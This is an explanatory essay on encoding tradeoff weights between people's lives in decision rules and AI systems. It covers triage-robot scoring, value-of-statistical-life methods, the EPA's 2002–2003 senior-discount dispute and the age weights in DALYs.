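# Should AI systems encode explicit tradeoff weights between people's lives?

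## How a decision rule can weigh one life against another

Public bodies often have to decide whose death to prevent. Transplant services have fewer donor livers than patients who need them. Intensive-care units can run out of beds, and environmental regulators must decide how much industry should spend on cutting pollution that shortens some lives. Many of these bodies use a formula, and some formulas give one person's survival more value than another's. Critics object mainly to how these formulas treat age and disability. They usually object to a *person weight*, a number that makes the same benefit count for more or less depending on who receives it.

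Designers of autonomous machines now face the same problem. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of flying and ground robots that finds casualties, measures their vital signs, classifies their injuries and ranks who should get help first. The team was built for the DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes another entry, which was field-tested in the competition's first round. Its developers call it a decision-making agent, and want human oversight so that such robots aid experts rather than replace them. The EU's AI Act likewise classes emergency patient triage as high-risk and requires human oversight. But Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance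 at the Joints*, a review of drone swarms in disaster response, points out that a triage protocol contains judgements about who comes first before any supervisor acts.

Should anyone write person weights into a machine that acts on its own? If so, who is entitled to choose the numbers?

### The scoring rule

Most formulas of this kind fit one general rule. For each person an option affects, the rule multiplies three numbers: the person weight, the probability that the person benefits, and the size of the benefit. It then adds up the products for each option and selects the option with the highest total.

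score of an option = sum over people of (person weight × probability of benefit × size of benefit)

Economists call this a weighted social welfare function. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) argue that machine-learning researchers should adopt it as a design goal. They stress that a planner chooses the weights, which no amount of data can supply. Setting every weight to 1 is also a choice, and it makes people count in proportion to what they stand to gain. They extend this point to accuracy, arguing that a developer who trains a model to be right as often as possible has treated correct predictions as the good to distribute and given everyone the same weight.

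The person weight is only one of four places where values enter the rule. Another is the *benefit measure*, the unit in which the rule counts what a person gains, such as a life saved, a year of life, or a year adjusted for the patient's health. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) ask whether to save one 20-year-old who might live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would live ten years each. Counting lives favours the older group by three to one, while counting years favours the 20-year-old by 60 to 30. They think the answer is unclear, and argue that doctors cannot avoid the question by appealing to medical need, because every medical criterion for allocation already contains a value judgement.

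A benefit measure can also go wrong because it stands in for something else. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a program that US health systems used to pick out patients for extra help. The program predicted the cost of a patient's care as a substitute for how ill the patient was. Black patients had worse access to care, so less was spent on them at the same level of illness. As a result, they were considerably sicker than White patients at any given score, even though the program used no person weight for race. Correcting this would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

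Much of the prediction is a matter of fact, but instruments measure some people less accurately than others. Longo cites a trial of heart-rate measurement by drone in which the overall error was 14.3 beats per minute and a third of the recordings failed. Blood, dirt and skin tone were among the factors that affected performance. Someone whose pulse the drone cannot read may get a low score for reasons unrelated to their chance of survival.

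Acting on a prediction also requires judging which mistake is worse. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) separates this judgement from the prediction itself for models that advise patients whether to go to an emergency department. If a missed emergency is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the model should advise the patient to go whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). With *r* at 1 the threshold is 50 per cent, and with *r* at 5 it drops to about 17 per cent. Two doctors who agree on the probability can therefore give different advice because they choose different values of *r*. These ratios weight errors rather than people, but a rule that set a different *r* for different patients would introduce weights on people.

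Finally, an *exclusion rule* forbids a decision-maker to use a stated characteristic, such as age, as a ground for choosing. It adds no number to the sum. Its scope is often unclear because age can appear in all three factors at once: an explicit weight, the years a patient has left, and the chance that treatment works.

### A drone and two people

In a hypothetical case, a rescue drone has power for one trip and two people need it. The drone has a 0.5 chance of saving the first, who is 30 and would then live another 50 years. It has a 0.9 chance of saving the second, who is 75 and would then live another 12 years.

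| Rule | Score for the 30-year-old | Score for the 75-year-old | Drone goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, equal person weights | 0.5 | 0.9 | the 75-year-old |
| Life-years, equal person weights | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | the 30-year-old |
| Lives, person weight of 2 for the younger | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.9 | the 30-year-old |
| Coin toss | none | none | either, with equal chance |

If the operator counts lives, the younger person gets the drone only with a person weight above 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5). Counting life-years instead sends the drone to the younger person even when the person weights are equal, and the older person would need a weight above about 2.3 to reverse that. Equal person weights therefore do not settle the choice. Counting life-years has the same effect as counting lives and weighting each person by their remaining years, which here favours the younger person by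 50/12, or about 4.2 to 1. An operator could truthfully deny having an age weight and still send the drone as if it had one.

How much the prediction matters also depends on how benefit is measured. If it is measured in life-years, the younger person's chance could fall from 0.5 to 0.22 before the drone changed course, whereas if it is measured in lives, that chance would have to rise above 0.9 to change the drone's course.

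Now suppose the law forbids the operator to choose by age. The life-years rule has no explicit age weight, so a narrow reading of the law changes nothing. A wider reading treats remaining years as a proxy for age and forbids using them too. The operator then has to go back to counting lives, which sends the drone to the 75-year-old. Persad and colleagues would object because they think the death of someone who has lived few years is worse in a way that counting lives leaves out. Advocates of the *fair innings* argument, that everyone has a claim to a normal span of life, hold a similar view.

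A coin toss uses none of these numbers. According to Hirose's *Schelling on Numbers*, the philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that a rescuer who can save either one person or five others should flip a fair coin, so that each has an equal chance of survival. In the drone case, a fair coin gives both people the same chance of the trip, but the younger person then survives with probability 0.25 and the older with probability 0.45. To equalise their chances of survival, the operator would have to favour the younger person nine times in fourteen, and calculating that ratio requires the predictions again.

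Persad and colleagues grant that lotteries are quick, need little knowledge of the candidates and resist corruption, but they object that a lottery treats someone who would gain 40 years exactly like someone who would gain four months. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose a weighted lottery, a compromise they take from the philosopher John Broome. On this view, everyone who needs the good has a claim to it, and stronger claims should get a better chance, but no claim should get a chance of zero merely because another is a little stronger. They add a reason specific to software: predictions contain errors, and if many decision-makers rank people with the same model, the errors fall on the same people every time.

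The compromise is attractive, but it still requires choosing how to measure the strength of a claim. The 75-year-old gets the drone with probability 0.64 if the measure is the chance of rescue, while the 30-year-old gets it with probability 0.70 if the measure is expected life-years.

### Statistical and identified lives

The drone's operator knows which two people are waiting, but a pollution regulator can't know in advance whose deaths a rule will prevent. If a rule lowers the yearly risk of death by one in 100,000 for each of a million people, it avoids ten expected deaths a year. Each of those ten is a *statistical life*, meaning one expected death avoided by spreading small risk reductions over many people. Regulators often give a statistical life a money value, scaled up from what people will give up for small reductions in their own risk.

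Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, traces the contrast to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1968 that the public would flood the post office with coins for a six-year-old girl who needed an operation to live until Christmas, while few would mind a tax decision that let hospitals decline and caused slightly more deaths. Żuradzki also distinguishes two situations that people tend to confuse. In one, a particular person was saved but we can't find out who. In the second, which may include mass vaccination, there is no fact about who would otherwise have died. He uses "statistical" only for the second.

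Ethicists disagree about whether it matters morally that a person at risk can be identified. In one of Żuradzki's examples, Alice will die unless someone acts, and so will one of four other women, but nobody knows which. A rescuer can save either Alice or the unidentified woman. Both choices save one life, so they are equally good if only outcomes matter. A defender of priority for Alice can reply that she has the strongest complaint, because at the moment of decision she faces certain death while each of the others faces a one-in-four risk. Żuradzki finds several arguments of this kind unconvincing. The question also arose in the debate over AIDS spending in Africa, where some ethicists favoured prevention because it would save more lives, and others held that people who were already ill came first even if fewer survived overall.

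When engineers write a rescue rule into software, everyone it will affect is still unidentified, so the engineers are in much the same position as the regulator. But when the drone arrives, the same rule chooses between two particular people. Roff (2018) makes a related point about driverless cars in *The folly of trolleys*. Such a car takes a long series of actions under uncertainty, whereas the trolley problem poses a single choice with known results, whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The moral choices lie in the objectives that engineers gave the car beforehand.

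### Explicit and implicit weights

A weight is explicit if somebody wrote it down, and *implicit* if nobody did but an observer can infer it from the decisions that a rule, an institution or a model produces. This inference is hard because different weightings can produce the same decisions. For example, someone who watches drones fly to younger people cannot tell whether the operator counts lives with an age weight above 1.8 or counts life-years with no age weight.

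Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, developed a way to separate how much weight a policy gives each kind of household from how much that household gains. They first estimate the gains from a randomised experiment. Then they look for the person weights that, combined with those gains, best reproduce the order in which the programme ranked households. They tested the method on PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty scheme. The ranking fits a weight for Indigenous households 11.7 per cent lower than for other households, even though Indigenous households were more likely to be in the scheme, because they gained much more from it. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes any outcome left out of the analysis has no value, and that it recovers weights consistent with the policy, which may not be the ones officials had in mind.

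Researchers have begun to do the same with language models, though so far mostly for things other than people. Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability of an emergency, asked separately for its advice, and calculated the relative weight on missed emergencies and needless visits that best explained the answers. This ratio differed widely between models, and even between reasoning settings of one model, in ways clinicians could not easily have anticipated. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times worse than a needless visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in needless visits. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) fitted weights on four principles of medical ethics, including autonomy and justice, to choices in 50 clinical dilemmas. The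 25 physicians on the panel often disagreed with one another, but each model tended to repeat the same answer, so a hospital system that relied on one model would apply one set of priorities to everyone.

### How a weight gets into software

The most direct way to set a person weight is to write it into the objective, the quantity that the software tries to maximise. With a language model, an instruction in plain words can have the same effect. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios and told several small, now old, models to show high or low levels of traits such as fairness or moral desert. Fairness meant that nobody counts for more because of identity, group or past conduct, which amounts to equal person weights. Moral desert meant favouring patients with more moral merit. The best model, with repeated sampling, matched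 the requested trait in well over 80 per cent of cases, against about half without instructions. In a later demonstration, *ALIGN* (2025), a model had to choose between an injured thief and a less badly injured person who had tried to stop the theft. By default it treated the thief first. When instructed to value moral desert, it reversed the order, so the instruction worked as a person weight even though it contained no number.

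Training data can also introduce a weight. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, note that medical records understate illness among people with poor access to care, and that a model trained on those records does the same. To measure the effect of flawed data, they deliberately corrupted seven datasets. Having few members of a group in the training data did less harm than researchers usually assume, but wrong labels could do far more when combined with other data that revealed group membership.

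Exclusion rules are hard to enforce in code because a model can infer the excluded characteristic from other data. An engineer can delete the field for age and leave a dozen others that reveal it, and a drone's camera will still record grey hair and a slow walk. Ceccon and colleagues measure how much information remains by training a separate model to guess the missing characteristic from the rest of the data. Running that check for age requires keeping people's ages on file.

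## The lower value for older people in US air pollution analysis

In September 2002 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published two estimates of the benefits of a clean-air bill. In one of them it cut the value of preventing an older person's death by 37 per cent. Older people and environmental groups protested, and the agency dropped the adjustment in May 2003. Most of the bill's benefits disappeared in that estimate, mainly because of other assumptions, although some accounts blamed the age adjustment. Even with the adjustment, the value of preventing a death ended up higher for an older person than for a younger one.

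### How economists price a small risk

A regulator comparing avoided deaths with dollar costs needs a price for small changes in the risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the *value of a statistical life* (VSL) for this group is $10 million. The VSL doesn't measure what any of them would pay to escape certain death.

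Nobody sells a 1-in-10,000 reduction in risk as such, so economists look for choices that reveal its price. Most use the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. As Aldy and Viscusi (2007) explain in *Age Differences in the Value of Statistical Life*, a plain comparison of safe and dangerous jobs would mislead, because the safest jobs tend to pay best: richer people want more safety, and safe jobs often need more education. Economists therefore use regression to compare workers who are otherwise alike:

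log of wage = constant + effects of the worker's traits + effects of the job's traits + γ × risk of death at work + error

The number γ is the proportional rise in pay that goes with each unit of extra risk. If an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk raises a $50,000 salary by 2 per cent, the premium is $1,000 and the VSL is again $10 million.

Other economists use surveys to ask people what they would pay for a stated reduction in risk. The EPA calculated its standard figure of $6.1 million, in 1999 dollars, by averaging the results of 26 studies, 21 of wages and five of survey answers.

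The workers in these studies were on average 35 to 40 years old, whereas cleaner air mostly prolongs the lives of older people. When the EPA analysed a 1999 rule on sulphur in petrol, it estimated that the people who would benefit were over 70 on average. Workers also choose their jobs, at least partly, and often die suddenly in accidents, whereas people don't choose to breathe polluted air, and it can cause long illnesses. The EPA thought that some of these differences called for a lower value and others for a higher one. Its science advisers told it that timing was the only characteristic of a risk it should adjust for.

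### From a life to a life-year

A single VSL treats a death that costs 40 years of life like one that costs ten. The *value of a statistical life-year* (VSLY) separates them. Economists calculate it by treating the VSL as the present value of equal yearly amounts over the time a person has left:

VSL = VSLY × [1 − (1 + r)^−L] / r

Here L is the number of years remaining and r is the discount rate, which makes later years count for less. At a rate of 3 per cent, 40 remaining years are worth 23.1 times the value of one year, so a VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left gives a VSLY of about $433,000. For a 75-year-old with 12 years left, the multiplier is about 10 and the total is $4.3 million. Without discounting, that total would fall to $3 million, because 12 years are 30 per cent of 40.

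A constant VSLY thus works like the life-years rule in the drone case. Here it makes the older person's survival worth 43 per cent as much as the younger person's. Aldy and Viscusi call the method seemingly neutral. It assumes that people value a year of life equally at every age, which economists can test.

### The Clear Skies estimates

The Clear Skies bill, which President George W. Bush proposed in 2002 and Congress never passed, would have cut power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury by about 70 per cent. EPA's *Technical Addendum* (2002) put the health benefits in 2020 at $93 billion in a base estimate, which used one VSL for everybody, and $11 billion in an alternative estimate. Costs in that year would have been $6.5 billion, less than the benefits in either estimate.

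For the alternative estimate, the EPA discarded the 21 studies of pay and kept the five surveys, whose estimates averaged $3.7 million. It then multiplied this figure by 0.63 for older people, which gave $2.3 million. The text sets the cutoff for older people at 70, but the tables set it at 65.

The factor of 0.63 came from British surveys about road safety. It was the ratio of a 70-year-old's willingness to pay to a 40-year-old's in results the economist Michael Jones-Lee reported in 1989. His 1993 results gave a ratio of 0.92. The EPA wrote that it chose the lower number to show the largest effect an age adjustment could have. That is a reasonable way to test an estimate, but the result appeared in the summary beside the base estimate, where readers could easily take it for the agency's view of what older people were worth.

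The alternative estimate also differed from the base estimate in ways unrelated to the lower value for older people. The table below is a rough reconstruction from EPA figures, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Value of deaths avoided in 2020 |
|---|---|
| None: base estimate, 11,900 deaths at about $7.4 million each | $89 billion |
| Count only deaths that follow short-term exposure, about 7,200 | about $54 billion |
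| Use the survey VSL of $3.7 million, with no discount for delayed deaths | about $34 billion |
| Value only the years lost, usually five | about $14 billion |
| Multiply the values for people over 65 by 0.63 | $9 billion |

The factor of 0.63 accounts for about $5 billion of the $82 billion gap in health benefits when applied last, as here. A lower value for chronic bronchitis accounts for another $2.4 billion, because the EPA switched from what people would pay to avoid the disease to an estimate of what it costs.

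These changes multiply one another, so the share due to age depends on the order in which they are applied. The discount would have removed much more if it had been applied directly to the base estimate. Aldy and Viscusi calculate that cutting the value by 37 per cent for everyone over 65 would have lowered the bill's mortality benefits by 28 per cent. The EPA ran a similar test with factors that varied by age, and its total fell by 41 per cent with Jones-Lee's 1989 results and by 8 per cent with his 1993 results. Even the largest of these reductions is much smaller than the drop from $93 billion to $11 billion.

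The first change in the table was a judgement about epidemiology. Studies that follow people for years find more deaths from fine particles than studies of day-to-day changes in pollution. The EPA's science advisers had repeatedly recommended using the long-term studies. The alternative estimate assumed that long-term exposure had no additional effect, which cut the estimated number of deaths by about 40 per cent.

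### Why older people's deaths counted for more

The fourth row of the table had the odd consequence that each year of life was valued more highly for people over 65 than for people under 65. The EPA assumed that pollution shortens most of its victims' lives by five years, whatever their age, because people with serious heart disease have about that long to live. For deaths from chronic lung disease, it assumed six months. To get a value per year, it spread $3.7 million over 35 years for people under 65 and $2.3 million over ten years for people over 65. The older group's value per year was higher because its smaller total was divided among far fewer years.

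EPA valued the death of a 40-year-old who died of pneumonia and lost five years of life at $0.79 million, and that of a 70-year-old who lost five years at $1.25 million. After an adjustment for rising incomes, the figures for 2020 were $1.0 million and $1.6 million. The final values therefore favoured older people by about 1.6 to 1, even though the calculation began with a 37 per cent discount for them.

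The discount still lowered the value of the older person's death, which would otherwise have counted for about $2 million before the income adjustment. The older person's final value was higher because the analysis assumed that a 40-year-old killed by pollution would have had only five years to live, not because it gave special regard to the old. The EPA acknowledged that five years might be too many or too few, and that about a fifth of the deaths outside chronic lung disease would be among people under 65, some of whom might have lived much longer.

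### Protest and withdrawal

In the spring of 2003, the EPA was holding public sessions around the country on how to better protect older people from pollution, and critics of the discount used them to attack it. The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* reported that demonstrators at the University of California, Los Angeles, session wore stickers that read "Senior Discount, 37% Off". One speaker warned that "Seniors' votes will not be discounted 37%." By then the EPA had also used the discount in its analysis of a rule on snowmobile emissions.

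The protesters directed most of their anger at John Graham, a former Harvard professor who ran the regulatory review office in the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Graham replied that recent analyses had valued each year of life at $172,000 for people under 65 and $273,000 for people over 65. (The 2002 document gives slightly lower yearly values in its text, but its values per death match his.) His statement was correct, but it did not answer the protesters' objection to the 0.63 because it defended a later step in the calculation that partly depended on that number.

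On 7 May 2003 Christine Todd Whitman, the head of the EPA, announced that the agency had stopped using the discount and would not use an age-adjusted analysis in its decisions. But she also conceded that Graham's method would still accompany the agency's studies, according to ElderLawAnswers' *Bush Policy Places Lesser Value on Lives of Elderly*, a summary of the New York Times report. Graham continued to defend counting life-years. On 20 May Senator Joseph Lieberman wrote to him to complain about the administration's attitude to older people's lives despite its statements "aimed to quiet protest", in a letter included in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* (2003).

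Ten days later Graham sent federal agencies a memo saying he had advised the EPA to drop the factor so that the VSL would be the same at all ages. He told the other agencies not to use it either. By then, a survey of older Americans had failed to reproduce the number, and Jones-Lee himself had told a newspaper that he "certainly wouldn't argue for my 1982 figure", as the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* records. Graham also warned in the memo that a simple VSLY could seriously understate the benefits of rules that mainly help older people. But he still recommended that agencies present results by both VSL and VSLY, according to a paper from the Federalist Society.

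After the withdrawal, EPA's *Technical Addendum* (2003), published that September, kept the alternative estimate but removed the 0.63. The agency spread the full $3.7 million over ten years for people over 65, which gave $434,000 a year, and left the younger group at $172,000 a year. Since it still assumed the same five lost years for most deaths, an older person's death counted for about two and a half times as much as a younger person's. The agency justified the higher yearly value by pointing out that older people have savings to spend on their health. It did not claim that the sudden jump at 65 was realistic, and wrote that it lacked the data for a smooth curve.

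Without the age discount, total benefits in 2020 were $113 billion in the base estimate and $23 billion in the alternative, and most of the gap between the two estimates remained.

### What willingness to pay shows about age

Economic theory does not settle how VSL should change over a lifetime. Older people have fewer years to gain, which lowers what they would pay for safety. Young adults have many years ahead but little money, and they cannot easily borrow against future earnings. Models that allow for this tend to predict a VSL that rises through early adulthood, peaks in middle age and then declines.

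Aldy and Viscusi tested the prediction with US pay data. They calculated workers' risk of death by age as well as industry, whereas earlier researchers had given every worker in an industry the same risk. The distinction mattered because the average 60-year-old in manufacturing was 80 per cent more likely to die at work than the average 30-year-old. For the year 2000 they estimated a VSL of $3.2 million at ages 18 to 24, $9.9 million at 35 to 44 and $3.8 million at 55 to 62. Part of the difference is due to year of birth rather than age, since people born later expect to earn more and live longer. After allowing for this, they found that the VSL peaked at 46 and was 35 per cent lower at 62.

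This is close to the 37 per cent that the EPA had taken from Jones-Lee. Using their own estimates in the Clear Skies analysis, Aldy and Viscusi valued the benefits to people over 65 in 2010 at $22.9 billion, compared with $23.8 billion under the discount, $37.8 billion under a uniform VSL and $15.9 billion under a constant VSLY. Their results therefore supported a reduction of about the size that caused the protests, but were inconsistent with a constant VSLY, because the value of a life-year also rose and then fell with age.

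This does not prove that older people value their lives less. The data stop at 62, and most of the people the bill would have saved were older than that. Pay also reflects both what employers offer and what workers want. Older workers have fewer injuries but are more likely to die from them, which affects what an employer will pay. Other studies found different patterns with age. In one, VSL levelled off after the early fifties. In another, it was highest at 61 to 65, although that study also produced impossible negative values for younger workers.

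*A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2024) restates the estimates that allow for year of birth, giving values in 2022 dollars of $6.1 million at age 18, $14.3 million at 46 and $9.4 million at 62. An agency that followed these numbers would have to value an 18-year-old's survival below a 62-year-old's, which few defenders of a senior discount would welcome. Someone who favours the young because older people have had their fair innings would want the reverse, so the fairness argument and this evidence about what people pay cannot be used to support each other.

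Aldy and Viscusi write that willingness-to-pay estimates, not equity, should determine whether VSL varies with age. This is a position about whose values a regulator should count. They also suspect that the public objected more to lowering the value for older people than to using different values for different ages, and that few people would have complained about a higher value for children.

Other governments had already adopted lower values for older people. In a 2000 analysis of tobacco regulations, Canada used a VSL that was 25 per cent lower for people over 65. The European Commission recommended in 2001 that member countries use a VSL that declines with age, and it later began to use a VSLY, according to Resources for the Future's *Valuing Reductions in Mortality Risk*.

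### Age in later US analyses

Kniesner and Viscusi write that the senior discount disappeared after Clear Skies and did not reappear until 2022, in the EPA's work on the social cost of greenhouse gases, an estimate of the damage from each additional tonne emitted. Deaths make up the largest part of that damage, and many of them would be among people over 65.

The analysts say they divided a VSL of $12.6 million by the remaining life expectancy of a person of median age, which gave about $326,000 a year. They then multiplied this by the remaining life expectancy at each age. Kniesner and Viscusi calculate that this method gives $24.8 million at birth, $12.6 million at 40, $7.2 million at 60 and $2.8 million at 80. An 80-year-old's death counts for 78 per cent less than a 40-year-old's, about twice the reduction that people had protested against in 2003. This time there was no explicit factor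 like 0.63 for protesters to cite, because the difference came from the benefit measure.

They object that the analysts did not discount future years, which makes each year's value too low, and that they held this value constant although it appears to rise with age. Both choices lower the value given to older people. At 60, the estimate from pay data is $10.6 million rather than $7.2 million.

A second US agency has proposed an explicit weight in favour of children. In 2023 the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed a VSL of $11.6 million for adults and $23.2 million for children, after reviewing surveys that asked parents what they would pay to reduce risks to their children and to themselves. Kniesner and Viscusi consider the surveys too inconsistent to support a doubling. In one French study, parents valued reducing risks to their children 2.6 times as much as reducing risks to themselves,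 but the figure for other adults in the household was 2.5. The commission had already used the doubled value to assess a rule on window-blind cords. The rule's estimated costs still exceeded its benefits, and the commission adopted it anyway, as the law allowed.

### One value for rich and poor

Kniesner and Viscusi recommend using a single VSL for people of all ages in most cases and keeping the VSLY for measures that extend life only briefly, such as a drug for a terminal illness. A single VSL is still a choice about weights, because it overrides differences in what people would pay, and income is one of the main causes of those differences.

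Suppose a poorer person would pay $500 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death and a richer person would pay $2,000. These choices imply VSLs of $5 million and $20 million. A regulator who uses $10 million for both doubles the first figure and halves the second. Many people would think this clearly right for clean air, which everyone breathes. It is harder to defend if the poorer person pays for it through higher electricity bills, because the rule may then make them spend more on safety than they would choose to.

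The EPA's advisers told the agency to raise the value of life as national income grew, but to ignore income differences between people alive at the same time, partly "because of the sensitivity of making such distinctions". This distinction is difficult to justify on economic grounds alone. The EPA accordingly raised its VSL by 28 per cent for 2020, because Americans would be richer then than in 1999, but used the same value for rich and poor Americans in 2020.

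Later guidance went further and allowed weights based on income. Circular A-4 is the OMB document that tells federal agencies how to compare costs and benefits. Its 2003 version, issued after the Clear Skies dispute, told agencies not to use age-adjustment factors. A new version in November 2023 told agencies that used a VSLY to choose a larger one for senior citizens. It also let them, without requiring it, give more weight to a dollar of benefit or cost when it fell on a poorer group:

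weight = (group's median income / national median income)^−1.4

The reasoning was that an extra dollar matters more to someone with less money. A dollar to a group with half the national median income would count as $2.64, and a dollar to a group with twice the median would count as 38 cents.

Applying these weights to a uniform VSL corrects for income twice, because the uniform value already corrects for it. If willingness to pay is proportional to income, as in the example of $5 million and $20 million, the weighted values are about $13 million for the poorer person and $8 million for the richer. If an analyst instead applies the weights to a uniform $10 million, the values are about $26 million and $4 million.

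On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the OMB to revoke the 2023 version and restore the 2003 version, which had no formula for income weights. Agencies could still use one VSL for rich and poor, which involves implicit weighting.

### Benefits without a price

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that its earlier figures had suggested more precision than the science could support. The uncertainty was real, but the agency had long had other ways to handle it. In 2002, for example, it published two totals for Clear Skies, along with tests in which the base estimate fell by as much as 42 per cent or rose by more than 180 per cent.

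An agency can give weight to lives without pricing them. It can report the number of deaths next to the dollar figures and let an official decide whether preventing them justifies the cost. The EPA did something similar with mercury in 2002, when it described the harm without pricing it and warned that the total was therefore too low. But when a decision depends on whether the priced benefits exceed the costs, anything without a price counts as zero. The same would be true of software that simply maximises the total, because no official would consider the unpriced effects.

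If health effects are given no dollar value, the base estimate of the Clear Skies bill's benefits in 2020 falls from $96 billion to about $3 billion, most of it from clearer views in national parks. That is less than the bill's costs of $6.5 billion. With health effects included, the benefits exceeded the costs even in the estimate that applied the senior discount. About three-quarters of the deaths the bill was expected to prevent were among people over 65.

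## Age weights in measures of disease and the fair innings argument

International health agencies had been weighting years of life by age for almost a decade when the EPA published its senior discount. In 1993 the World Bank introduced the *disability-adjusted life year* (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, to help planners compare the harm done by different diseases. Its formula counted a year of life at 25 more than twice as much as a year at 70. The designers published the formula, defended it against critics, and dropped the age weights in 2012.

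### How the age weights worked

Researchers calculate DALYs by adding the years people lose by dying early and the years they live in poor health. They multiply the years in poor health by a severity score between 0 (full health) and 1 (equivalent to death) before adding them. The first Global Burden of Disease study used this method to estimate how much death and illness each major disease caused worldwide in 1990.

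Christopher Murray, a physician and economist, was the measure's main designer. Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, treated the value of time at different ages as one of four "social choices" that any such measure has to make. The later and more widely used version of his formula is:

weight = 0.1658 × age × e^(−0.04 × age)

Here e is about 2.718. The weight rises from zero at birth to a peak at age 25 (1 divided by 0.04), then falls slowly. It is about 0.68 at age 5, 1.52 at 25 and 0.71 at 70. The weight is above one only between the ages of about 8 and 55.

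The constant 0.04 sets the shape of the curve. The other constant, 0.1658, rescales the weights so that the worldwide total of DALYs is the same with or without them. OHE (2002), a literature review from Britain's Office of Health Economics, points out that a single-country study would need a different constant. The World Health Organization (WHO) used 0.1658 everywhere for simplicity, so in national studies the weights could change the total as well.

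### Who chose the constants

Murray discussed two possible reasons for the curve. One was productivity, since wages also rise and then fall over a lifetime. His 1994 paper bases the formula on the other reason, that children and elderly people depend on adults. Someone between 20 and 50 is more likely to have a child or an ageing parent to look after, so their illness harms other people too. He later cited a 1993 survey in which students and elderly people thought good health mattered more at some ages than at others. He also used answers from 116 people from developing countries who had attended a tuberculosis training course over five years.

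Very few people were involved in choosing the value 0.04. According to OHE, Murray consulted a group of public health experts, who answered, saw a summary of the group's views and then answered again. He judged that only values between 0.03 and 0.04 gave a reasonable pattern, and he also relied on "an informal polling of the advisory board". A value of 0.03 would have moved the peak weight from age 25 to age 33.

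Murray argued that the exact value made little difference to the results, but he also reported that they depended on whether the study used unequal weights at all. The important decision was therefore to weight ages unequally, which he supported with an argument about social roles and limited survey evidence. OHE criticises the DALY's designers for seeking only the views of health professionals on a measure meant to guide health spending for whole populations.

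### The effect of discounting

The original DALY also discounted future years at 3 per cent, so a year of life 60 years from now counted for about 17 per cent of a year now. Murray argued that people prefer benefits sooner and that the future is uncertain. He also worried that, without a discount, society should put all its health spending into eradicating diseases and none into treating the sick, because eradication saves lives every year without end. He described 3 per cent as about the lowest rate acceptable to economists who favoured discounting and about the highest acceptable to public health practitioners.

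Age weights and discounting partly offset each other. The table applies the formula to the hypothetical deaths of a newborn and a 20-year-old, who would otherwise have lived to 80, and a 70-year-old, who would otherwise have lived to 85.

| Method | Newborn | 20-year-old | 70-year-old | 20-year-old's death relative to 70-year-old's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years lost | 80 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Age weights only | 85.9 | 66.1 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
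| 3% discounting only | 30.3 | 27.8 | 12.1 | 2.3 |
| Both, as in the original DALY | 33.0 | 35.0 | 7.1 | 4.9 |

Age weights alone nearly double the advantage of the 20-year-old over the 70-year-old. Discounting removes most of that increase, because the younger person's extra years lie furthest in the future. The combination is worst for babies. A newborn loses 20 more years than the 20-year-old, but the newborn's death counts for slightly less because the years with the highest weights are still decades away.

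*The Disability-Adjusted Life Year (DALY)*, a World Bank working paper (Homedes, 1996), gives an example that uses a slightly smaller constant from the first version. A girl who dies of polio at five loses 35.85 DALYs. If she dies at ten, the loss at that point is 36.85, although she has five fewer years left.

Age weights and discounting also changed totals in practice. *Estimating the economic and social consequences for patients*, a study of people diagnosed with sleeping sickness in three Zambian provinces, put the loss at 285.2 DALYs without either adjustment and without long-term disabilities. Age weights raised the total to 336.1, and adding discounting then lowered it to 221.5. A health ministry comparing sleeping sickness with another disease would need to know whether each study had used age weights, discounting or both.

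### Anand and Hanson's objections

In *Disability-Adjusted Life Years* (1997), the economists Anand and Hanson found both adjustments unacceptable. They held that a year of life has the same value whoever lives it. They also asked why, if social roles justify a higher weight at age 25, the designers had not weighted people by occupation, tax bracket or productivity.

Murray stated that age and sex are the only personal characteristics that mean the same in every culture. An archived WHO page, *Disability weights, discounting and age weighting of DALYs*, likewise lists race, socioeconomic status and occupation among the characteristics the calculation ignores. This principle explains why age is convenient for an international study, but not why a year of life should be worth more at one age than at another.

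Murray and his colleague Arnab Acharya gave a better answer in a 1997 reply. They argued that age weights are not unfair in themselves, because everyone can expect to pass through every age. The philosopher Dan Brock also thought this was the one good reason to weight by age but not by other traits. A weight for race or income would follow the same people all their lives, whereas an age weight raises and lowers the value of each person's years as that person ages. This answer works for people who live a full life, but it works less well for a child who dies at five, having had only low-weighted years.

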